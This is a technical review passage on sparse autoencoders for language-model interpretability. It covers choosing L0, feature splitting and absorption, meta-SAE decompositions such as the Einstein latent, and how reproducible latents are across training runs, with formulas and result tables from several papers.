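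Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model. In the toy model, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions was lowest at the correct L0, so measuring it might help find the right value elsewhere. On Gemma-2-2b, a related measure suggested an L0 of around 200. SAEs with about that L0 also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in which a classifier recognises a property from a few latents. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100.

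Agreement between the two measures is some evidence that these SAEs are too sparse. But the benchmark tests how well latents encode properties that people have labelled, so it can't show whether an L0 of 200 gives the units that the model computes with. There may also be no single right L0. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer and others more mixed.

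### Do latents combine predictably?

The arguments so far concern the dictionary that minimises the loss, and training may not reach it. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) examines a case in which the minimum should favour merging especially strongly, where feature B occurs only when feature A is present. Two latents, one for A alone and one for A and B together, can then represent every input. This reduces the L1 penalty when both features occur from 2 to 1.41, and no other feature has to give up its latent. With an ideal encoder, the best dictionary under an L1 penalty provably merges two such features.

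Plascencia put 256 features into 64 dimensions and varied how many of them came in pairs of this kind. A strict test counted a feature as recovered only if some latent had a cosine of at least 0.95 with it. None of 200 trained SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a latent that met the criterion for merging two features. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with dense codes, in which the share of active latents was 10 to 28 times the share of active features. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained in the more usual way on small random batches, gave the same result.

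These SAEs performed unusually badly. They used a plain L1 penalty with $\lambda$ no higher than 0.01 and had no procedure for reviving latents that never fire. The data had an average of four to eight features active at once in only 64 dimensions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about merging in SAEs that do learn recognisable features. It does show that one cannot infer the trained dictionary from the minimum of an idealised loss, and that near-perfect reconstruction is possible even when few latents match any feature.

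Another approach is to look at the whole set of active latents. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compares the latents active when two features appear together to the union of those active for each feature alone. This test would detect a conjunction latent, which fires for the pair but for neither feature alone. It would also detect an encoder that silences the "blue" and "square" latents when both features are present.

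In toy models the latents mostly combined as expected. Bolik and colleagues generated up to 100 features in 50 dimensions and measured the overlap between the expected and observed sets of latents in three ways. Scores were typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is perfect. Very narrow dictionaries scored worse, mainly because some expected latents did not activate. But each feature occurred independently on 20 per cent of inputs, so any given pair occurred together on only 4 per cent. The data therefore lacked the frequently co-occurring features on which Till's argument depends.

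In language models, by contrast, adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20 and 60 per cent of the latents originally active on it. Bolik and colleagues tested 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, so that "shovel" might become "yellow shovel", and recorded which latents were active on the noun. The share that switched off rose with the number of adjectives. If latents behaved like a list of properties, the adjectives would have added some and left the rest in place. The losses occurred across several families of language model and several types of SAE. Some loss is inevitable in TopK designs, because the number of active latents is fixed and a new one can only come on if another goes off, but other designs lost latents too.

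Conjunction latents could explain part of this, because a latent for yellow tools might replace one for tools. Bolik and colleagues thought that explanation was incomplete, because SAEs designed to keep general latents active showed similar losses. They also judged that accidental overlap between directions was too weak to explain the effect.

Bolik and colleagues then looked at each lost latent's value before the encoder's nonlinearity. Among latents that had been active in earlier layers, about 80 per cent had values near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. They took this to mean that the latents had faded rather than been suppressed. But values near zero do not rule out conjunctions. In the encoder worked out above for Till's example, the latent for feature 1 alone also has a value of exactly zero when both features are present with equal strength.

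The language model also may not combine features by adding their vectors, as the toy model does exactly. Its earlier layers have already combined information from "yellow" and "shovel" before the SAE encodes the noun's activations. The network itself may therefore represent a yellow shovel as something other than a shovel plus the colour yellow, and comparing active latents cannot distinguish that from an effect of the dictionary.

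## "The" in mathematical prose: feature splitting and absorption

Unlike with a toy model, researchers have no list of a language model's ground-truth features to check a dictionary against, but they can train dictionaries of different sizes on the same layer and compare them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* with a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network behind most language models. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion examples of its 512 neurons' activations. The neurons themselves were hard to interpret. For example, one responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

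Bricken and colleagues were the first to describe feature splitting, which they saw when they used larger dictionaries. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, one firing mainly on the letters, one mainly on the digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose also split into latents for "the" in different branches of mathematics.

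All the dictionaries describe the same network. If the network computes with a single variable for "the" in mathematics, the larger dictionaries have split that variable. If it computes with a separate variable for each branch, the smaller dictionaries have merged several. It might also use neither kind of variable. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

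### Two readings of splitting

Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network has a very large number of true features, many of which point in similar directions. A small dictionary has to cover a whole cluster of similar features with one latent, while a larger one can begin to separate them. On this reading, larger dictionaries come closer to the network's true features.

Till's reading is almost the reverse. The network may have one feature for "the" and others for topics such as topology, and the narrow latents are conjunctions of the two. The sparsity penalty favours these conjunctions, as with the blue square. Wider dictionaries would then be further from the network's own features.

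On both readings, the latents in a family should point in similar directions, so a tight cluster of latents is no evidence that the network has a tight cluster of features. For example, suppose "the" and the branches of mathematics all have orthogonal directions, and each narrow latent is an equal mixture of "the" and one branch. Any two of these latents then have a cosine similarity of 1/2, because they share one of their two parts. If each also contains an equal amount of a general "mathematics" direction, orthogonal to the rest, the similarity rises to 2/3.

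A better test would compare "the" with other words. If the network simply adds a word direction to a topic direction, then changing the topic should have the same effect on the activations whatever the word:

$$x_{\text{the, topology}} - x_{\text{the, algebra}} = x_{\text{of, topology}} - x_{\text{of, algebra}},$$

where each $x$ is an average over many passages. Separate features for each use of "the" would not have to obey this equation. A large and consistent difference between the two sides would show that the network had computed something specific to the combination, which would count against Till's reading.

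If narrow latents are conjunctions, other common words should split along the same branches of mathematics as "the" does.

A one-layer model is a poor place to study the latents' effects on the output, because the path from the neurons to the scores for the next word is essentially linear. A latent for "the" in topology should raise the scores of nouns that are common in topology, but so would a topology direction on its own, and the effect of adding two directions is the sum of their separate effects. Only a network with further nonlinear layers can have a later step that responds to the combination but not to either part alone.

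Each reading could be right about different latents. "Base64 letters" and "base64 digits" look like conjunctions, since letters and digits also occur elsewhere. The third base64 latent is harder to explain as a conjunction because only encoded strings have the property "encodes ordinary text".

### A task with known variables

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) looked for splitting in a task where researchers already had a good idea of the variables involved. The language model GPT-2 Small is given text such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work found that some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, detect which name occurs twice and where, and that others then copy the remaining name to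 the output.

Three variables describe every such prompt: the answer (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. Makelov and colleagues approximated the activations $a(p)$ on a prompt $p$ as a sum with one vector for each:

$$a(p) \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{answer}} + u_{\text{repeated}} + u_{\text{order}}.$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation vector over all prompts. The vector for "answer = Mary" is the average over prompts with that answer, minus $\bar{a}$, and the other vectors are computed the same way. The model could perform the task with these supervised reconstructions in place of the original activations. Swapping one vector for another changed the corresponding variable with little effect on the others. The sum has no terms for combinations of variables, so in this task separate parts are enough to describe what the model uses.

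Newer SAE designs trained on the same kind of prompt gave researchers about as much control over the model's answer as the supervised vectors did. With a TopK SAE that had three active latents per input, for example, removing one latent and adding another could change the answer. Standard L1 SAEs did markedly worse, and those trained on general web text did worse still.

Successful edits do not show that the latents match the three variables. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have a separate latent for every combination of names and order, and exchanging one latent would then replace all three variables at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

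When they looked for latents that matched individual variables, they found two problems. The first, *occlusion*, appeared at a head whose input contains both names. Deleting either name there changes the model's preference for the right answer by a similar amount, so both matter. They tried dictionaries of 1,024 to 8,192 latents with several sparsity penalties. At the best penalty, they found a matching latent for 81 to 85 per cent of the answer names but for only 5 to 10 per cent of the repeated names. The standard for a match was low, guaranteeing only that the latent fired on at least a third of the prompts with that name and that at least a third of the prompts on which it fired had the name.

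The vectors for the answer names were slightly longer than those for the repeated names, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was the cause. They shortened the answer vectors inside the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they shortened the vectors, the more of the repeated names the new SAEs found. A dictionary can thus miss a variable that the model uses because a somewhat stronger variable shares the same activations.

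The second problem was *over-splitting*. The names can appear in only two orders, but the SAEs often spread this information over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts with the same name order. These sets hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning. SAEs with different random starting points or training data produced similar latents more often than chance would predict, so overfitting to a particular run cannot fully explain the splitting.

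Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data that formed two round clouds of points, one for each value of a binary variable. They found that a suitable random dictionary with many more latents has a lower loss than the seemingly ideal SAE with one latent per cloud, even with unlimited data. This is because the points in a cloud differ from one another, and a latent aimed at one part of the cloud can reproduce some of the variation that a latent aimed at the centre misses.

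In this third explanation of splitting, the new latents correspond neither to finer features of the network nor to conjunctions of its features. It fits "the" in mathematical prose less well, since the branches of mathematics are meaningful categories. But it means that splitting alone can't show that a network has more features than a small dictionary captured. Makelov and colleagues avoided calling over-splitting a failure, because the two-valued variable might not belong to the best sparse description of the model's activations. But the supervised vectors show that a single two-valued variable is enough to control the behaviour.

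### The latent that missed "short"

When a latent splits cleanly, a researcher can still find the pieces and recombine them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible problem, found by studying how the language model Gemma-2-2B identifies the first letter of a word. The prompt gives a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with a new word for the model to complete in the same way. The correct answer is always known, and a linear probe can recover it from the activations on the word.

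Some letters showed ordinary splitting. In one SAE, a latent fired on words and word fragments beginning with a lower-case "l" and another on those beginning with a capital "L". Together they identified words beginning with L much better than either alone.

In another SAE, a latent appeared to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S, but not on "short", where a latent for variants of "short" fired instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly. It therefore contributed roughly as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as the first latent would have.

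Chanin and colleagues then set latents to zero and measured how much the model's score for S fell relative to the other letters. On "short", the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the probe's direction from that latent, setting the rest of it to zero had no significant effect. The "short" latent had taken over supplying the information that the word begins with S, so they called the phenomenon *feature absorption*.

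A researcher who reads only examples on which the first latent fires could easily miss this, because all of them do begin with S and the exceptions are among the inputs on which it does not fire. Absorption also limits control. In a separate experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model would name by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off a latent that is already inactive does nothing.

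To measure absorption, they first identified the latent that classifies words by a given first letter, or the group of latents that do so together when ordinary splitting has occurred. They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but for which all of these latents were inactive. For each word, they estimated the effect of deleting each active latent. A word counted as a case of absorption if one latent had a clearly larger effect than any other and that latent's direction had a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classified correctly as beginning with that letter.

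Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and smaller sets for two other models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later measured an absorption rate of about 19 per cent for BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents.

The original measure probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which several latents share the absorbed direction or the general latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved the information about the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so deleting latents on the word has little effect.

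### Why the sparser code silences the parent

Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty when one feature implies another. Call "starts with S" the parent and "short" the child. The child never occurs without the parent, but the parent often occurs alone. Let the parent and child have orthogonal unit directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ and strengths $a$ and $b$, so that the activations are $x = a f_1 + b f_2$.

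Chanin and colleagues considered a family of SAEs in which a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. With decoder directions scaled to length 1, the latents and their directions are

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - \delta b), \qquad d_1 = f_1,$$

$$z_2 = \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\; b, \qquad d_2 = \frac{f_2 + \delta f_1}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}.$$

At $\delta = 0$, each feature has its own latent. As $\delta$ grows, the child's latent supplies more of the parent's direction and the parent's latent supplies less. As long as $a \ge \delta b$, the reconstruction contains $(a - \delta b) + \delta b = a$ of $f_1$, so it is perfect. The error term in the loss is therefore no lower when each feature has its own latent.

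The L1 penalty does distinguish between them. When both features have strength 1, it is proportional to

$$z_1 + z_2 = 1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. When the parent occurs alone, the penalty is the same for every $\delta$. The total loss is therefore lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the parent's latent is silent whenever the child is present. Counting active latents gives the same preference, although the count drops from 2 to 1 only when absorption is complete.

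Absorption is easier for an SAE to learn than the blue square case, because the encoder has to turn off only one latent. It also works when strengths vary, because the parent's latent can fire weakly to make up any shortfall.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the child's latent absorbed the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stopped firing when the child was present. The other two features were unaffected.

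In another run the parent's strength varied around 1, and absorption was only partial:

| Parent strength | Child strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The formulas above reproduce these values almost exactly with $\delta = 0.78$. They also suggest that absorption stopped there because, with a larger $\delta$, the child's latent would add too much of the parent's direction whenever the parent was weak, and no other latent could subtract the excess.

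Absorption can occur even when the child does not always imply the parent. When the child occurred without the parent in 5 per cent of cases, the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 of its normal strength if both were present. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, also absorbed the parent in a slightly larger toy model, because using one latent instead of two leaves room to represent something else.

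The derivation shows what solution the loss rewards, but training may not reach that solution, as Plascencia found in a more crowded toy model. The evidence that training does reach it in language models comes from cases such as "short".

### Scoring against a probe

Absorption counts as an error only if the researcher's chosen probe label, "starts with S", is the right standard. The model may not divide words this way, so an SAE with a high absorption rate might still describe the model correctly.

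We cannot answer this objection from the activations alone. "Short" always begins with S, so the vector $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. We can describe the activations on "short" either as a general S direction plus something specific to the word, or as a single direction for "short" that has a component along S. Both descriptions give the same vector on every input.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point in terms of sets. It treats a human concept as a set of inputs, and a latent as the set of inputs on which it fires. The two sets need not coincide. A latent that fires on all words starting with S except "short" still defines a set, even though English has no convenient name for it. Whether the exception counts as a hole depends on which set we compare the latent with.

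The local code for coloured shapes strengthens the objection. A dictionary with one latent per object would describe that layer exactly, but it could still score lower on a metric based on a probe for "red" because it lacks a general "red" latent.

The behavior of the later layers can settle the matter, and Chanin and colleagues have some evidence about it. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, the latent no longer affected the answer. The model therefore seems to identify the first letter of "short" from roughly the same direction it uses for other S words. If so, the general S direction is a better candidate for a unit of computation than either of the two latents.

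The absorption rate is computed without repeating that experiment for every word. It requires one latent to have a dominant effect, but the only required link between that latent and the probe is a cosine above 0.025. This threshold excludes little, because two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's space of about 2,300 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found had cosines of 0.05 to 0.15, which are harder to attribute to chance, but some counted cases could be words whose first letter the model identifies in another way.

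They also proposed a version of the measure that calculates what share of the probe's direction each latent supplies, instead of using deletion. This version is faster and works in every layer, but it no longer checks whether the model uses that direction, and the objection applies to it in full.

### Training against splitting and absorption

Several newer training methods are designed to prevent both effects. A *Matryoshka* SAE trains each nested part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activations on its own, so the general latents in the smallest part can't rely on more specific latents outside it. OrtSAE penalises latents for pointing in similar directions. Cross-sample consistency regularization (C²R), from Jin and colleagues, adds a penalty that depends on a whole batch of inputs.

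For each latent, C²R finds the other latent with the most similar direction. It squares the activations of each of the two latents, sums them over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the two results. Suppose that in a batch of 100 inputs the parent appears alone 20 times and with its child 5 times, matching the frequencies in Chanin and colleagues' toy model.

| Code | Total L1 | Sum of the two batch norms |
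|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 30 | 7.24 |
| Child's latent fully absorbs the parent | 27.07 | 7.63 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption, while the batch norms are lower with separate latents. The norms alone would be even lower, at 7.07, if the child's latent absorbed a third of the parent. To counter this, C²R multiplies the sum by the squared cosine between the two directions, which is zero when they are at right angles. Jin and colleagues' proof that the norms discourage absorption applies only above a threshold, which 88 per cent of the absorbing pairs in their SAEs exceeded.

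The comparison used SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five random starting points for each method.

| Method | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Average highest cosine with another latent | Preservation of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.19 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.08 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.07 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.963 |
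| Matryoshka | 0.04 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.960 |

The last column compares the model's predictions before and after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, with 1 as a perfect score. C²R reduced absorption by about two thirds without lowering this score. Matryoshka SAEs reduced absorption further but preserved the output slightly less well.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns specific latents to more general parents and lets a child fire only when its parent does. It also trains the general latents to reconstruct the activations before the specific ones add detail. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption, and both did better than TopK. The rigid structure left Tree SAEs with more latents that never fire.

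These improvements make latents more useful as detectors, since a "starts with S" latent with fewer exceptions is more reliable. They are much weaker evidence that the dictionaries have found the model's own units.

The absorption and splitting scores cover very little of a dictionary because both test only the 26 first-letter features. The splitting score also has almost no room to improve, since ordinary BatchTopK SAEs already average 1.10 latents per letter and the minimum is one. A dictionary could score perfectly on both and still have a separate latent for "the" in every branch of mathematics.

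A low absorption rate can also result from the SAE's design. In a Tree SAE, a parent cannot be inactive while one of its assigned children is active, whatever the network does. A parent that is always active with its child may also be unrelated to it. In one Tree SAE, Cao and colleagues found a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" that fired only when a latent for times and days also fired, usually weakly. They proposed a stricter test, in which both latents must point towards the "true" direction of the child's concept. But they obtained that direction by training a probe to predict when the child's latent fires, so the test cannot establish whether the model uses the concept.

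Less absorption does not always mean a better dictionary. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents, or removed the weighting by similarity, absorption fell sharply, but the reconstructions became significantly worse and the latents overlapped more.

Interventions on the model provide more relevant evidence, and the results are mixed. SAEs trained with C²R did better than BatchTopK SAEs on two tests of targeted edits, one of which measures the effect on probes. They did about as well as BatchTopK SAEs on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether changing selected latents alters one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. Removing most of the absorption had not made the latents noticeably more useful for editing the attributes RAVEL tests.

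## The Einstein latent: breaking latents into smaller ones

The narrow latents of a large dictionary might be features that a small dictionary had no room for, or conjunctions of features that the small dictionary already contained. Leask and colleagues developed two methods to distinguish these cases. They applied both to eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and checked the first method on two public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

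### Stitching dictionaries together

The first method, *SAE stitching*, works because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent. A researcher can take a latent from a larger SAE, with its encoder and decoder weights, and add its term to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. The error falls if the smaller SAE lacked that latent's information, but otherwise the information is counted twice. For example, if the smaller SAE already perfectly reconstructs a part $a\,d$ of an activation vector, where $d$ has length 1, a duplicate latent turns that part into $2a\,d$ and raises its squared error from 0 to $a^2$.

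Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues divided them into two groups by direction. They called a latent *novel* if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise. When they added latents one at a time, novel latents tended to lower the error and reconstruction latents tended to raise it. For the Gemma SAEs, the threshold was 0.4.

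Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel relative to the smallest. One fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error exceeded the larger one's by 0.48 on inputs where this latent did not fire and by 0.77 where it did. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10 per cent. The larger SAE's error was 18 per cent below the smaller one's original error, so the novel latents closed about half the gap.

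Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues linked each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary above the similarity threshold, then swapped each connected group as a whole. These swaps reduced the average number of active latents. By alternating additions and swaps, they could move in small steps from the 768-latent dictionary to one with 12,288. Some groups showed ordinary splitting, where one latent became two. In others, a single latent from the larger dictionary resembled several in the smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would resemble separate "blue" and "square" latents.

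The small dictionaries clearly miss information about the activations. The count of novel latents is less certain, because some compounds fall below the threshold. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions just reaches the threshold, but an equal mixture of three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each and counts as novel, even if the smaller dictionary already contains all three.

### Taking Einstein apart

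The second method trains a new SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of an existing one. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild those directions from a smaller dictionary, whose entries are called *meta-latents*. Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. On average, four meta-latents were active per direction.

One of the 49,152 latents fires on references to Albert Einstein. In one run, the meta-SAE approximated its direction, apart from a constant, as

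$$d_{\text{Einstein}} \approx 0.31\,v_{\text{scientist}} + 0.30\,v_{\text{famous person}} + 0.25\,v_{\text{astronomy}} + 0.21\,v_{\text{Germany}} + 0.20\,v_{\text{electricity}} + 0.19\,v_{\text{capital E}} ,$$

where the last term stands for words that begin with a capital E. A latent for rugby broke down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words beginning with R. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

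The squares of Einstein's six weights add up to 0.37, so if the six directions were at right angles, they would account for about 37 per cent of the squared length of the Einstein direction. Over the whole dictionary, the meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance. By chance, the best four of 2,304 random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions would typically capture only about 5 per cent of any given direction. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction could be something specific to him or further parts that the meta-SAE had no room for.

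Leask and colleagues also tested whether the parts made sense. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The wrong candidates were random latents, so "scientist" and "Germany" would probably be enough to identify Einstein. The score is good evidence that the parts are relevant, but a list with several parts missing could score just as well.

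The meta-latents closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary are therefore roughly sums of latents from a small one, which favours Till's reading of feature splitting.

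The Einstein latent also complicates the stitching result. Its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the 3,072-latent dictionary is 0.39, so stitching would class it as novel, but the meta-SAE breaks it into familiar parts. It could be partly novel and partly a compound, since those parts leave so much of its direction unexplained.

The resemblance between the two small dictionaries does not make their entries more fundamental. Any dictionary that covers 49,152 directions with only 2,304 entries must favour components that many of those directions share. "Germany" could be a variable in the network, or just what latents for German people, places and words have in common.

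### Does the network read the parts?

A sparse sum describes the geometry of the Einstein direction, and it would be the same whether later layers used the "Germany" component separately or responded only to the whole direction.

As with the latents for "the" in topology, the difference between these two cases appears only after a nonlinearity, on inputs that contain some but not all of the parts. Suppose Einstein has just three parts, each of strength 1. One network has a neuron for each part, and another has a single neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{scientist}} + x_{\text{famous}} + x_{\text{Germany}} - 2)$.

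| Parts left in the activations | Total output, one neuron per part | Output, one neuron for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 1 |
| All but "Germany" | 2 | 0 |
| All but "famous person" | 2 | 0 |
| "Scientist" only | 1 | 0 |

If separate neurons respond to each part, the effect of removing two parts is the sum of the effects of removing each, but if a single neuron responds to the whole, removing either part has the full effect and removing the other changes nothing further. An experimenter could remove these parts in GPT-2 and record the activations of the next layer's neurons. Measuring only the model's final answer would be less conclusive, because a network can process the parts separately and combine them later.

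Swapping one part for another would test more directly whether the model uses the parts separately. If "Germany" is a separate variable, replacing it with "France" in the activations on "Einstein" should make the model continue as though Einstein were a French physicist. The same neurons should respond to the same swap on "Goethe". If the next layer responds only to the whole latent, the swap should either do nothing or weaken everything the model recalls about Einstein. The experiment also needs a control that splits the same direction into arbitrary pieces of similar size. If edits with those pieces work equally well, the meta-SAE's decomposition is not special.

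Nobody appears to have run this combination of tests. The closest is an informal trial with cities by members of the same team. The large GPT-2 dictionary has one latent for Tokyo and one for Paris, and swapping them changed the model's preferred answers for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency all at once. The researchers then edited the Tokyo latent by removing its meta-latents for cities, names beginning with T and references to Japan, and adding one for the spelling of Romance languages. The preferred answers for Tokyo's language and currency changed to French and the euro, but those for its country and continent remained Japan and Asia.

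The edits could change one attribute without changing the others, as we would expect if the model reads them separately. But the model still preferred Japan to France after the researchers removed the part for Japan, although the gap in log-probability shrank from 5.8 to 1.0. Another successful edit moved Tokyo to France by adding a part for the ending "-us", and there is no convincing explanation for why that worked. The researchers found these edits by trying every combination of the two cities' parts, so some may have worked by luck. They also didn't run a control with arbitrary pieces.

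### Would another training run find Einstein?

Stitching and meta-SAEs both start from a trained dictionary, but another training run might produce a different one. Leask and colleagues found little evidence of this. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94 per cent of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with cosines of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42 per cent of latents were shared for dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the language model Pythia-160M,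 and 30 per cent for dictionaries of 131,072 on Llama 3 8B. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one run.

Some of the unshared latents were easy to name. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on stray characters inside longer words.

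Dictionary size and design explain much of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, who mostly used smaller SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured overlap across many more runs, including 96 of their main TopK design. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a close match, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. All the SAEs below had 16,384 latents and used layer 7 of GPT-2.

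| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per latent) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 11.8% |

In the TopK design with 64 active latents, the unstable share fell with longer training but levelled off at about 8 per cent, even after 10 billion tokens (pieces of text).

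The unstable latents often fired on word fragments or punctuation. Masking four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable latents' lower firing rate doesn't explain this, because their larger number more than made up for it. But the stable latents also reached higher activations, which probably explains part of the difference.

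However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupied much the same region of activation space, so they are not just noise. A toy model showed how this could happen. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions, and 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is because a vector in a plane can be written as a sum of a few directions in many ways, and different runs learned different ones. Those 20 features were real, so a latent's failure to recur doesn't prove that the network lacks the feature.

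A latent's stability also doesn't show that the network uses it. Two training runs with the same objective share that objective's biases, so both may learn a conjunction if it lowers the loss. SAEs with an L1 penalty are the most repeatable in the table, and L1 is also the penalty that most strongly favours "blue square".

The number of active latents creates a similar conflict. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active at once, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. Yet Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents produce mixtures of features, and their measurements on Gemma-2-2b suggested using about 200. The experiments used different set-ups, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the most repeatable dictionary could be one that has the same mistakes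 every time.

A researcher with only one dictionary can estimate which latents would recur in another run. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, six statistics from a single run ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for firing frequency alone.

### More data, different data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens, only 2 per cent of latents met Paulo and Belrose's standard for a match, compared with 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 5 million.

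Counting latents as matched whenever the encoder and decoder pairings choose the same partner overstates agreement. At 5 million tokens, 67 per cent of latents met this looser standard, but many partners had little in common. In one pair from a ReLU SAE, the first latent responded to medical topics and the second to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs began from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds would presumably agree even less.

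The choice of training data also affected how easy the latents were to describe. Ghosh and colleagues trained some SAEs on activations chosen to differ from one another as much as possible, rather than at random. Reconstruction became worse, but a language model could describe the latents better in 79 per cent of comparisons. The network was the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from the SAE's training.

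### When are two latents the same?

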